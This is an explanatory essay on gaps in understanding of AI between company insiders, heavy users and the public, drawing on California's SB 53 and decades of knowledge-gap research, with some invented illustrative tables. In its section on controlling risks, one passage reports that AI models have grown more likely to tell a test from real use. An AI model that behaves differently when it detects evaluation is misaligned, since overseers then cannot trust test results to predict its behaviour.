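# The gap in understanding between frontier AI insiders and the public

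## Which gap is meant, and between whom?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence that exists at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing computer code, answering medical questions and producing pictures. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading models, and most people know their work through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

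A model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers train it by having computers adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, using enormous collections of text and other data. They then refine the model, test it and decide whether to release it. Until release, only the company's staff and outsiders they give access to can use it, and some models are never released.

An insider is someone who works at a frontier AI company and has access to its unreleased models or internal test results. A programmer at a bank who uses the best released model all day is not an insider, however skilled, and neither is a professor of machine learning. A receptionist at a frontier AI company probably isn't one either.

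Lawmakers have needed a more precise definition of the frontier than "most capable". California set one in Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and singles out "large" developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. A court can easily apply a fixed number, but the frontier moves. The threshold counts only the computing used in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, points out that companies can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

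### Who oversees whom

In a democracy, voters choose and instruct legislators, legislators instruct regulators, and regulators check companies, so the average voter isn't expected to inspect an AI model. Companies should then answer to regulators, regulators to legislators, and legislators to voters, who can vote them out.

Senate Bill 53 has most of these links, with some information going to the public and some to officials. According to the summary in *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the bill requires large developers to publish a plan for managing the gravest risks, assess those risks and issue transparency reports. It also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up channels for reporting critical safety incidents. Companies that break the rules face civil penalties.

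One change to the bill shows how much the chain depends on the people in the middle. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Amendments removed that power and instead required the state's technology department to send the legislature recommendations every year, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators who cannot follow the recommendations will have trouble keeping the law up to date.

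At each link, somebody instructs a person who knows more than they do. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) describes parliamentary government as a series of such delegations and uses two terms from economics for how they fail. Adverse selection means picking the wrong agent because their real qualities were hard to see beforehand, and moral hazard means the agent does something else once nobody is watching. Strøm thought parliamentary systems were fairly good at preventing adverse selection but less reliable against moral hazard, partly because they lack transparency. The article is about governments, but moral hazard can also arise at the last link, from regulator to company, because the regulator cannot watch a company test its own models in private.

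### Three gaps that share a name

When people say that the gap in understanding of AI is growing, they may mean any of three gaps.

The citizen gap is the difference in how much members of the general public know about AI. It may follow education, income or age. The gap between younger and older people could widen while the gap between graduates and non-graduates narrows, so a claim about the citizen gap is incomplete unless it names the groups being compared.

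The user gap separates people who work with the strongest available tools every day from people who do not. Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, described this gap when he wrote of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability", quoted in Axios' *The three realities of AI*, a news analysis from April 2026. He complained that many people tried the free version of ChatGPT once and based their view on that session. Paying for a better model does not close the gap by itself, because progress has been quickest in work with checkable answers, especially programming. Someone who buys the best model and asks it for holiday advice may notice very little of that progress.

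The company gap separates insiders from everyone else, including outside scientists and governments. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers often do not disclose their training data, the safety problems that came up during development, or the results of internal tests. Companies also have stronger models in house than the ones they sell. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. More education does not remove it. A machine-learning professor is at the top of the citizen gap but is still outside the company gap, along with people who know nothing about AI. The professor also cannot get the missing information by rebuilding a leading model, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

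The user gap and the company gap are easy to confuse, because both seem to depend on who has the better model. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (July 2026) ranks people from free users through paid users, power users and preview users up to an "insider class" that tests models others can only read about. Anyone with money and patience can reach the levels below preview, but preview access and above require permission. OpenAI, for example, first gave its model Sol to trusted partners and selected organisations, and Anthropic kept its model Mythos to a small number of trusted organisations while it sold the less powerful Fable to the public. Preview users are hard to classify because they are not insiders, but for some weeks or months they know things about a model that the public cannot find out, even by paying.

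These gaps can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company's staff know 40 facts that matter for the safety of their newest model, and the company has published 20 of them. An average graduate knows 12 of the published facts, and an average person who left school early knows 4. Over the next two years, the government pays for a good public course on AI. Meanwhile, the company builds a stronger model and tests it far more thoroughly, but publishes only a little more.

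| Facts that matter for safety | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the company's staff | 40 | 100 |
| Published | 20 | 30 |
| Known to an average graduate | 12 | 16 |
| Known to an average early school-leaver | 4 | 12 |

The citizen gap has halved, from 8 facts to 4. The company gap, measured against an outsider who has read everything published, has grown from 20 facts to 70. The course succeeded, and everyone in the country knows more than before. But a legislator who looked only at citizens' test scores would conclude that the problem was going away, because the test could not cover the 70 unpublished facts, which its writers did not know either.

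It can go the other way too. If the company published all 100 facts in a long technical document, the company gap would close for those who read it, and the readers would mostly be people who already knew a lot. (The knowledge gap hypothesis, from 1970, is the claim that media coverage in general tends to work like this.)

### What there is to understand

"Understanding AI" covers at least four subjects: how it works, what it can do now, where it is heading, and how well its developers control its risks. A person can know a lot about one of these and very little about another.

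How AI works is partly textbook material, and a teacher can explain the idea of training in an afternoon. It is much harder to explain why a particular model gave a particular answer, and experts often can't do it either. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers frequently cannot trace how an input leads to an output, because what a model has learnt is spread across so many parameters. Insiders have some advantage over outside scientists because they have direct access to the model, but much of the ignorance is common to everyone and so isn't part of the gap between insiders and the public.

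Knowledge of AI's current abilities goes out of date. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Models released later in 2026 have already exceeded that. Abilities are also uneven. A model that answers expert questions in science may miscount the objects in a picture. People who use AI regularly learn a good deal about what it can and can't do, at least in the kind of work they use it for.

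Insiders see the next AI model before anyone else does, but beyond that they are forecasting where AI is heading, like other people. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible between now and 2030. In July 2026 a group that included the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, reprinted by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They warned that progress might outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and "our" includes the signatories themselves. They also wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but outsiders have no way to check the basis for that belief.

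How well developers control the risks is the subject that matters most for oversight, and the one where a company's private knowledge counts most. Its staff know which safeguards failed in testing and what they did about the failures. But insiders don't know everything about this subject either. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release fail to predict how a model behaves in the world, and they note that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. Even if a company disclosed all its results, the evidence would still be uncertain.

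Existing tests of AI knowledge hardly cover this last subject. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviewed these tests and sorted their content into general knowledge and use, checking what an AI produces, relying on it sensibly, and keeping control of AI agents that act on a user's behalf. All of these concern a person and the tool they are using, so someone could get full marks without knowing whether any company keeps its safety promises.

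### Thinking one knows, and disagreeing

Researchers can ask people how much they know, or they can test them. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus et al., 2025) calls what people think they know "subjective knowledge" and what they do know "objective knowledge." Asking is easier, and most of the older questionnaires on AI measure only subjective knowledge.

People's ratings of their own AI literacy match their test scores poorly. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan both a self-rating and a test. The teachers marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and they answered multiple-choice questions. One question asked which of four tasks calls for a high "temperature", a chatbot setting that makes the output more varied (the right answer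 was brainstorming new costumes for game characters). The twelve correlations between four self-rated scores and three tested ones ran from .07 to .24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Even the highest means that self-rating accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in test scores. Some 43 teachers rated themselves high and scored low, while 59 rated themselves low and scored about average.

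These were volunteers from one profession's mailing lists, so the exact numbers may not apply to other people, but studies of other groups support the same conclusion. Verí pooled three samples of German-speaking adults, 2,765 people in total, and found a correlation of .055, with a margin of error that includes zero. That estimate is less certain than the sample size suggests, because all three studies come from one research programme and the largest, which dominates the result, reports figures that are not quite consistent with each other. Still, the evidence would have to be very different to justify using self-ratings in place of a test.

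If pollsters find that graduates' confidence about AI is rising faster than other people's, they have found a growing gap in confidence. The gap in knowledge may be growing too, but they would have to test people to find out. Courses may change confidence and knowledge by different amounts. Among the 186 teachers with earlier training in AI, Zhang and colleagues found 75 who rated themselves slightly above average but scored around average or below. They report such overestimation only among trained teachers, yet in their discussion they describe trained teachers as better judges of themselves. These two readings are hard to reconcile, so it is still unclear whether training causes overconfidence.

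Tests have their own weakness, because somebody has to decide what counts as knowledge. Zhang and colleagues object that one well-known test covers technical terms that most teachers have no reason to know. A group can score lower on vocabulary and still be able to judge whether a chatbot's answer is good.

Another gap is plain disagreement. Axios sorted people into three groups: power users; doubters, who still think of AI as a glitchy chatbot; and resisters, who understand the technology, think they know where it is going and want no part of it. These groups are a journalist's rough categories and nobody measured them, but the distinction is sound. An hour with a current model might change a doubter's mind, but a resister already understands the technology. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still differ on whether its benefits justify its risks, because they care about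 different things or because one of them has a job at stake. A researcher would have to show that a resister got some fact wrong before counting them as uninformed.

### What would count as widening

A gap widens when the difference between the same two groups, on the same subject, is larger at a later date than at an earlier one. A single survey can show that a gap exists but not whether it is growing or shrinking. A gap can widen even when both groups learn more. If one group's correct answers rise from 20 to 30 per cent and another's from 60 to 80, the difference between them grows from 40 points to 50. The ratio between their scores, however, falls from 3 to about 2.7, so a writer could report the same figures as a narrowing. The difference in points is the more natural measure here, but either can mislead if the writer doesn't say which it is.

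Evidence on the citizen gap must come from a test, rather than a self-rating, given at least twice to representative samples with questions of equal difficulty. Keeping the difficulty equal is hard because the right answer to "can AI do this?" may change between rounds. The test must also be hard enough. In the Taiwanese study, 19 teachers scored too high for the test to measure differences between them. If many people score that high, a ceiling effect will make the others seem to catch up even while the top scorers keep learning.

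Measuring the user gap requires the same kind of test, but on what current models can do. It would preferably follow the same people over time, because the group of daily users changes. If many beginners start using the strongest tools, the average daily user's knowledge may fall, which would make the gap appear to shrink even though no individual knows less. Heavy users may also have known more from the start, so a difference between them and other people does not prove that heavy use caused it.

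Measuring the company gap requires evidence about what companies have and what they disclose, which a quiz of the public cannot provide. This evidence includes how many months pass between a model's first use inside a company and its public description, how much stronger the internal models are than the released ones, what share of its safety tests the company publishes, and what outside testers and regulators may see. If the delay lengthens or access shrinks, the gap is probably widening. Much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and some becomes public only later, through an audit, a court case or a former employee. Any estimate of the current gap is therefore partly a guess about undisclosed facts.

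## Why can more news leave people further apart in what they know?

Most research on gaps in knowledge between citizens starts from *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970). The paper proposed that when the media put more information about a subject into a society, people of higher socioeconomic status learn it faster than people of lower status, so the gap between them "tends to increase rather than decrease". It called this the knowledge gap hypothesis. Socioeconomic status means a person's standing by education, income and occupation, though the paper measured it by education alone.

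The claim is that less educated people learn from the news more slowly than more educated people, so they may learn a good deal and still fall further behind. One of the article's examples is a campaign to inform the people of Cincinnati about the United Nations. It mainly reached men, younger people and the better educated, who needed it least.

The claim assumes that knowledge of the subject does not shrink during the period under study. It also assumes that coverage has not reached the point where more of it teaches people nothing, or that, if it has, this point may come at a different level for each group. The hypothesis was meant mainly for science and public affairs news of fairly general appeal. It was not expected to hold for stock market quotations, society news, sport or gardening, where interest presumably matters more than schooling. AI news includes both kinds. A report that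 a new model failed a safety test is science and public affairs news, while advice on using a programming assistant is closer to a gardening column.

### Five causes

Suppose a newspaper reports that a new AI model behaves better when it can recognise a test. Tichenor and colleagues gave five reasons why educated people would learn more from a report like this.

Communication skills are one, since people with more schooling usually read and understand such a text more easily. Stored knowledge is another. A reader who already knows that companies test models before release is more likely to notice the headline and will see at once why the finding matters. Social contacts help too, because educated people tend to move in wider circles and are likelier to hear the story discussed. Then there is selective exposure: people choose what to read, and the more educated choose more news of this kind.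 (People also tend to interpret and remember news in ways that fit what they already believe.)

The remaining cause is the media system. In 1970 most science and political news appeared in print, which higher-status people read more. Editors also dropped a story once it stopped being new. Advertisers repeat a message until nearly everyone knows it, but newspapers rarely repeat science news that way.

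### The evidence in 1970

The hypothesis predicts that, over time, knowledge of a heavily publicised subject should grow faster among more educated people. It also predicts that, at any one time, education and knowledge should be more strongly correlated for heavily publicised subjects than for less publicised ones.

Tichenor and colleagues checked the prediction about time against four national polls, taken from 1949 to 1965, that asked Americans whether people would reach the moon. The share who thought so rose from under 20 per cent to over 80 among the college-educated, and reached 38 per cent among people with only a grade-school education. The gap between the two groups grew from less than 20 percentage points to more than 42.

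It is unclear how much of this the media caused. The paper acknowledges that the polls did not measure what anyone read or watched, that schooling changed over those 16 years, and that the college group contained more young people by 1965. The polls also differed in wording, with the 1954 poll asking about the next 50 years and the others about the next 20. A bigger problem is that the paper counted a prediction as knowledge. Astronauts first landed on the moon in July 1969, so someone who said in 1949 that this would not happen within 20 years was wrong by a few months, if at all. Surveys that ask when AI will be able to do something have the same weakness.

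The article also cites a study of how Americans heard that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had lost power in 1964. Educated people heard sooner, and the gap in awareness widened over two days. But nobody knows about a sudden event at first, so any such gap has to widen before it can narrow.

A newspaper strike in 1959 made it possible to study the reverse case, in which news disappears. Merrill Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Stanford, gave an 11-question current events test to people in a community whose newspapers had been on strike for a week and to people in a nearby community whose paper still came out.

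| Average correct answers | High-school education | College education | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers on strike | 4.07 | 4.51 | 0.44 |
| Newspaper published as usual | 4.38 | 5.46 | 1.08 |

If the strike caused the contrast, it lowered the average score by almost one correct answer among college-educated people and by about a third of one among the others. The paper calls this reading tentative. Nobody had tested either community before the strike, and the community without a strike was smaller, less industrial and generally of higher status. Even so, the figures show that a narrow gap isn't necessarily a good sign, since the gap was smaller in the community where both groups knew less.

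The same paper reports an experiment that tested the prediction about publicity. In April 1968, interviewers visited a sample of 600 people in Minneapolis and St. Paul and asked each to read two science articles from newspapers. After each article, the interviewer took it back and asked what it had said. The experts quoted in the articles then rated the accuracy of each statement the reader had recalled, and a reader's score was the number of statements rated above the middle of the scale. The measure of publicity was how often the topic had been on the front page of a local daily in the previous year. The researchers then calculated the correlation between education and score.

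| Correlation of education with understanding | More publicised topics | Less publicised topics |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and biology, first article read | .109 | .032 |
| Medicine and biology, second article read | .264 | .165 |
| Social science, first article read | .278 | .228 |
| Social science, second article read | .282 | .117 |

All four comparisons go the way the hypothesis predicts, but the differences are small. For the first article, the paper reports that publicity made no statistically significant difference. For the second, it reports that the correlations were significantly above zero only for the more publicised topics. That is weaker support than it sounds, because one correlation can be significantly above zero and another not, even when the two aren't reliably different from each other. Even the largest difference, .282 against .117, comes from groups of 91 and 97 readers,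 and chance alone would produce a difference that big about one time in four.

Tichenor and colleagues concluded only that most of their data "tend to be consistent" with the hypothesis. They also thought gaps could close if heavy coverage lasted long enough. They assumed, for example, that after the moon landing practically everyone accepted that people could reach the moon. But they considered this an exception, because editors usually lose interest in a topic before slower learners catch up, especially in science, where news of each finding soon replaces news of the last. Their evidence came mostly from print, so they left open whether television, which people of all educational levels watched, might even out knowledge instead.

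### Measuring a gap that grows and then closes

Whether a gap has widened can depend on whether it is measured as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio, and over a long enough period it may shrink by both measures. Suppose researchers ask equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates over ten years about one fact, that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. The percentages in this example are invented.

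| Year | Graduates who know | Non-graduates who know | Difference in points | Ratio | Correlation with education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 | 2.0 | .14 |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 20 | 2.0 | .22 |
| 5 | 80% | 40% | 40 | 2.0 | .41 |
| 10 | 98% | 90% | 8 | 1.1 | .17 |

From year 1 to year 5, the gap quadruples in percentage points, while the ratio stays the same. By year 10, the gap has almost closed on both measures. But non-graduates are three times as likely as graduates not to know the fact in year 5 (60 per cent against 20), and five times as likely in year 10 (10 per cent against 2). Because the same figures can be described in so many ways, it is safest to publish the percentages themselves.

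The gap closes after year 5 because of a ceiling effect. Graduates had only 20 points left to gain and non-graduates had 60, so the gap had to shrink if non-graduates kept learning. The gap in knowledge of this one fact did shrink, since nearly everyone now knows it, but the gap in knowledge of AI as a subject may not have, because graduates may have gone on to learn things that the question did not cover.

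*Learning about climate politics during COP 21* (De Silva-Schmidt, Brüggemann and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of ceiling besides a test that is too easy. People may stop learning because they feel they know enough, or because the media they use carry nothing new for anyone who has the basics. The researchers used these ideas to explain why the knowledge gap had unexpectedly shrunk among 1,121 Germans questioned before and after the 2015 climate conference in Paris, a time of heavy coverage. On a seven-question test, the average score of people who started with three or more correct answers fell from 3.80 to 3.60, while the average for the rest rose from 1.14 to 1.76. The test was hard enough, as only five people had got everything right at the start. The researchers therefore suspect that the coverage was too shallow to teach the better informed anything, though they did not analyse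 it to check.

Part of the narrowing is probably regression to the mean. The researchers sorted people by their first score on a multiple-choice test, so some lucky guessers landed in the high group and some unlucky ones in the low group. The lucky guessers tend to do worse the next time and the unlucky ones tend to improve, which would shrink the gap even if nobody learnt anything. Regression to the mean cannot explain why the average for the whole sample rose by 0.22, so there was some learning. But the hypothesis is about differences in education, and the study gives it some support, because among people with similar first scores, the more educated did slightly better at the end.

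### What the pooled studies found

Single studies like these often disagree, so researchers have twice pooled them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies' results. *Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis* (Hwang and Jeong, 2009) covered 35 years of research and found an average correlation of .28 between education and knowledge.

That is a moderate correlation. Squaring .28 gives about .08, so differences in education account for about 8 per cent of the variation in what people know. If education and knowledge both follow the usual bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with more education would be the better informed about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Many people with little schooling therefore know more than many graduates. But the averages still differ, which matters when millions of people vote.

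Hwang and Jeong's results went against both of the 1970 predictions about the gap's growth. The gap was no larger in later years than in earlier ones, and no larger for issues with more publicity than for issues with less. The evidence came from 71 results in 46 studies, according to a researcher's blog post, *Knowledge Gap Research* (2010), which quotes the paper's conclusion that it "does not offer strong support for the knowledge gap hypothesis". Cecilie Gaziano, a communication researcher who had reviewed the field before, published a critique. In their reply, *Response to "Notes on 'Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis'"* (2010), Hwang and Jeong wrote that the way they had tested the hypothesis seemed to cause the most concern.

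They also found a smaller gap for health and science than for social and political topics, and for local or personal issues than for international ones. According to the blog post, education also mattered less when researchers counted the arguments people could list, good or bad, than when they asked for facts. Researchers who survey people about AI will therefore probably find a wider gap if they ask for facts than if they invite people to list risks and benefits.

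Ten years later, *What we do and don't know* (Lind and Boomgaarden, 2019) pooled studies published between 1966 and 2018. Like Hwang and Jeong, it found that more educated people know more. This held wherever researchers had collected the data, but only for subjects that were not politically contested. Unlike Hwang and Jeong, it also found support for the central claim that more media information widens the gap. Television left gaps unchanged, while print and, even more so, online media seemed to widen them.

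Both meta-analyses find a gap, but they differ on whether more information widens it, possibly because they compared different things. Hwang and Jeong compared issues with more and less publicity, whereas Lind and Boomgaarden's results on television, print and online media concern what people use. A famous issue may have no wider a gap than an obscure one, because its basic facts have reached almost everyone, while education may still make more difference among heavy readers of online news. Lind and Boomgaarden's later analysis also includes another decade of studies, from a period when online news was growing, and online media had the strongest widening effect.

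Comparing correlations across studies is a crude method in any case. In the invented example above, the correlation rises to .41 and then falls to .17 as the fact becomes common knowledge. If some studies measure an issue while the correlation is rising and others while it is falling, their average may show no trend even though every gap widened and then closed. Following the same people over time would provide much better evidence, but few researchers have done it. For now, it is well established that the gap exists, and it is reasonable to expect it to widen with print and online news, though it may not always happen.

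*Tracing Knowledge Gaps* (Wirz, de León and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on why online news might widen gaps. In the spring of 2020, the researchers tracked the desktop browsing of 874 people in Germany and Switzerland and then asked them about COVID-19. More educated people read more news of every kind, including news about the virus. But COVID-19 did not take up a significantly larger share of their news once the researchers allowed for age, sex and country. Less educated people also did not learn less from what they read. Education made a difference to knowledge on only one question, where the virus came from, and there each relevant article seemed to help less educated people more than it helped the more educated.

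This suggests that selective exposure matters more than reading skills, because the less educated could learn from the news but saw less of it. The finding about extra learning is fragile, since only 18 people in the low-education group had read anything on the virus's origin, and Wirz and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect among the well informed. They found no education gap in knowledge of how dangerous the disease was, which mattered to everybody's safety.

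### When party matters more than schooling

Lind and Boomgaarden found that education predicts knowledge only on uncontested subjects, as the belief gap hypothesis would lead one to expect. This hypothesis, which Hindman (2012) tested in *Knowledge Gaps, Belief Gaps, and Public Opinion about Health Care Reform*, holds that in a polarised country, whether people call themselves Democrats or Republicans predicts what they know and believe about a contested issue better than their education does.

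Washington State Magazine's *Believe it or not* (2013) describes surveys that asked Americans about the health care law before and after the president signed it. The questions were factual, such as whether the law required all Americans to have health insurance or pay a fine. Hindman told the magazine that differences in the answers were "predicted entirely on political affiliation, not by educational level". A later analysis of three national surveys, *The Knowledge Gap Versus the Belief Gap and Abstinence-Only Sex Education* (2015), found that gaps had developed between liberals and conservatives on abstinence-only sex education, while gaps between status groups had not widened.

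Education still matters once a subject becomes political. Saldaña, McGregor and Johnson, in the *International Journal of Public Opinion Research*, found that education affected belief gaps, but that its effect varied by issue and political affiliation. Some of the apparent gap may also come from guessing, since people who don't know the answer can pick the one that makes their party look good.

Whether a subject is contested depends on the country as well. Climate change divides Americans by party, yet in the German study of the Paris conference, people who doubted climate science learnt neither more nor less than others. If AI becomes a party issue in some countries, surveys there could show a shrinking education gap simply because educated people on each side have started giving their own party's answer. Nobody would need to have learnt anything. (Conflict can also make people pay attention,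 which is a different way for it to shrink a gap.)

### Which of the causes apply to AI?

All five causes plausibly apply to what citizens learn about AI from the news, though some have changed since 1970.

Stored knowledge probably gives a large advantage, because reports on AI use many terms that editors no longer explain. But it can also mislead, because knowledge of AI goes out of date, whereas the hypothesis assumes that knowledge does not shrink. Someone who learnt in 2022 that chatbots were bad at arithmetic and then stopped reading now holds a false belief that someone who never followed the subject may not hold. On questions about current abilities, people who were well read a few years ago could do worse than beginners, which would be a real reversal of the gap and not a ceiling effect.

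Chatbots could either widen or narrow the gap that comes from differences in communication skills. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective* (Morisco, 2026) suggests that they shift the inequality from getting information to checking it. More educated people would be more likely than less educated people to question an answer and compare it with other sources. The paper is theoretical and has no data. One could also argue that chatbots narrow the gap, because they explain things at whatever level a person asks for and repeat them as often as needed. Tichenor and colleagues found that science news lacked this kind of repetition. Both effects could be real, and studies of how people actually use chatbots would be needed to show which is larger.

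Social contacts should also matter, because people who work beside heavy users of AI hear what the tools can do. But the effect may be modest. *Does Interpersonal Discussion Increase Political Knowledge?*, a meta-analysis of 134 studies, found a correlation of only .15 between how often people discuss politics and how much they know about it, and some of that must be because informed people enjoy the discussion more.

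Selective exposure is, if anything, easier now than in 1970. A newspaper reader at least saw the science page while turning past it, but people online can go for months without opening an article about AI. Changes in the media system also affect people who don't seek out news. In a survey of eighteen Western countries, *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions* (2026) found that people who used traditional news, especially public broadcasters, tended to know more about politics. Those who got news from social media and messaging apps typically knew less and believed more that was false. A meta-analysis, *Do people learn about politics on social media?*, found no evidence of political learning in its observational studies. AI may differ from politics, but people who scroll past many posts about AI may not learn anything from them. The old problem of editors moving on to new stories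 is also worse with AI, because a new model often replaces the last one in the headlines before most people have heard what the last one could do.

The hypothesis is a weaker fit for the gap between daily users of the strongest AI tools and everyone else, because it is about learning from the media, and these users learn mainly by trying things. Prior knowledge and helpful colleagues give some users a head start, but more news coverage would not obviously widen or narrow the gap.

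The knowledge gap hypothesis does not explain the gap between AI companies and the public. It compares groups of citizens who could, in principle, read the same newspaper, and it covers only information that has already entered society. A company decides whether outsiders may see its test results, and a reader's skill or interest cannot make up for results that it doesn't publish.

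## Do schooling, interest or the medium decide who learns?

Some of the five causes that Tichenor and colleagues listed in 1970 concern what people are able to do, such as read a difficult article or connect it with what they already know. Another, selective exposure, is partly about what people want to do. If less educated people fall behind because they lack skill, further coverage should keep widening the gap until the better informed have nothing left to learn. But if they fall behind because they have little use for a piece of news, they should catch up once it starts to matter to them.

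Researchers have also blamed the medium, because reading a newspaper takes more effort than watching television. David (2009), in *Learning from the News*, combined these explanations by treating learning as a series of steps, from coming across the news to knowing what it reported. Opportunity, ability and motivation affect each step. Someone with no internet connection cannot read an AI company's safety report. Someone with a connection may not care to read it, and someone who does care may find it too difficult to finish. All three would do equally badly on a test about the report, so their scores would not show which obstacle each had faced.

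### Deficits and differences

*Deficits, Differences, and Ceilings* (1977), by James Ettema and F. Gerald Kline, is the classic case for motivation. The deficit view is that less educated people learn less because they lack something, such as reading skill or background knowledge. The difference view is that they can learn as well as anyone but use that ability on other things. For example, a farm worker who cannot name the finance minister may know a lot about pesticide rules.

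Ettema and Kline preferred the second view and restated the hypothesis to match. In their version, when the media provide more information about a subject, people who want it or can use it learn faster than people who don't, so the gap between the two groups widens. This version no longer divides people by status. A gap between graduates and non-graduates should grow only where graduates have more reason to learn, and should shrink where non-graduates have as much reason or more. For example, warehouse workers whose employer is about to let an AI system set their shifts might learn more about such systems than lawyers in the same town.

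The restated version is almost too easy to defend, because whenever a group fails to learn something, one can say that its members weren't motivated. A fair test has to measure motivation separately from knowledge.

*Knowledge gap effects in a health information campaign* (Ettema, Brown and Luepker, 1983) came close to such a test by studying a community before and after a campaign to teach people about heart disease. Before the campaign, education predicted how much people knew, while age and feeling at risk of a heart attack did not. Afterwards, the reverse was true. The campaign seems to have closed the gap between more and less educated people and opened one between people who had a personal reason to listen and those who did not.

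Ettema and Kline would have expected this, though Ettema worked on both studies. A predictor can also be statistically significant in one survey and not in the next without its effect changing much. Heart disease is a favourable case for the theory because the basic facts are simple and a frightened person can use them the same day.

### Quarrels in small towns

Donohue, Tichenor and Olien, who proposed the original hypothesis, had already revised it in *Mass Media and the Knowledge Gap* (1975). According to Jeffres, Atkin and Fu's *Knowledge and the Knowledge Gap* (2011), they used data from several studies of local issues, including logging, river pollution and regional government. People described in their own words what they had heard about an issue, and the researchers counted the accurate statements.

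A set of university lecture slides, *The Knowledge Gap Hypothesis* (2017), lists the revisions to the hypothesis. The gap is likely to shrink when people see a conflict over a local issue, and when an issue immediately and strongly affects the place where they live. It is more likely to widen in a pluralistic community with many sources of information than in a homogeneous one where people share the same informal channels.

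A quarrel could plausibly have this effect because editors keep returning to it, as they rarely do to a science story, and each side keeps repeating its case. People also have a reason to follow it if their job or drinking water is at stake. In a small town, they hear about it even if they never open a newspaper, because the engineer and the logger use the same shop and know the same people. In a city, the engineer may have specialised reading and well-informed colleagues that the logger lacks.

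The gap may have shrunk partly because of how the researchers measured knowledge. People answering an open question get credit for anything they know, including things no quiz writer would think to ask. Donohue and colleagues themselves distinguished "knowledge of" a subject, meaning familiarity with it and the events around it, from "knowledge about" it, which is more formal and analytic. A whole town could learn from a dispute over river pollution which factory discharges waste, without anyone learning much chemistry. Researchers also cannot assign disputes to towns at random, so towns that have them may differ from other towns in ways that also affect knowledge.

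Conflict doesn't always close the gap. *Knowledge Gaps, Social Locators, and Media Schemata* (Fredin, 1994) found a "gap of disaffection" in a controversy over public schools. Among women, but not men, those with more education knew more, partly because they trusted the government less and thought the news media less fair. Presumably their distrust gave them a reason to find things out for themselves. If so, motivation mattered here too, but it helped people who already had an advantage. Conflict should narrow the gap only if it gives less educated people at least as strong a reason to learn as it gives everyone else.

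### How education and interest combine

Researchers have used three models of how education and motivation together produce knowledge. The invented scores below, out of 10, show the survey results we would expect under each model.

| Model | Uninterested non-graduates | Uninterested graduates | Interested non-graduates | Interested graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal association | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
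| Rival explanation | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Motivation-contingency | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

In the causal association model, education increases knowledge by making people interested. Graduates and non-graduates with the same interest know the same amount, but a larger share of graduates are interested. Suppose interested people score 7 and uninterested people score 3. If 60 per cent of graduates and 20 per cent of non-graduates are interested, graduates average 5.4 and non-graduates 3.8.

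In the rival explanation model, interest comes from something other than schooling, such as a person's job or an illness in the family, and predicts knowledge better than schooling does. Education still adds one point, whether or not a person is interested. In the motivation-contingency model, the knowledge gap between more and less educated people depends on their interest. It is three points among uninterested people and one point among interested people.

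If a scandal then made everybody interested, the education gap would disappear under the causal association model. It would stay at one point under the rival explanation model, although everyone would know more. Under the motivation-contingency model, the gap among people who had not cared before would shrink from three points to one. So a survey that finds a link between interest and knowledge doesn't show that raising interest would close the education gap.

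*Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis: Education, Motivation, and Media Use* (Kwak, 1999) provides some support for the motivation-contingency model. It found that during the 1992 US presidential campaign, the knowledge gap between education groups was smaller among people who were more involved in the campaign, measured by what they did as well as how interested they felt. The gap was also smaller among people who watched television news more often. The effect of paying attention to newspapers on the gap depended on how interested people were in the campaign.

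None of this proves that getting involved makes up for a lack of schooling. People with little education who take an active part in a campaign are unusual. Many of them may have been well informed before they started, in which case their involvement would not explain their knowledge.

Liu and Eveland (2005), in *Education, Need for Cognition, and Campaign Interest as Moderators of News Effects*, tried to replicate the finding that television news benefits less educated people more. They also examined campaign interest and "need for cognition" (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). They expected all three characteristics to change the effect of television news differently from that of print news, but found only mixed support. They wrote that the literature on whether higher-status people gain more from the same news "is full of findings inconsistent with the original expectation" that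 they do.

The German survey around the 2015 Paris climate conference allows a rough comparison of education and interest in the same people. When De Silva-Schmidt and colleagues held only sex, age and income constant, a difference of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in education went with a difference of 0.34 standard deviations in knowledge after the conference. The figure for education fell to 0.18 when they also held constant how important people found climate change, how easy they found the coverage, whether they doubted climate science and what they had known beforehand. Adding media use lowered it to 0.15. The figure for personal importance was 0.09.

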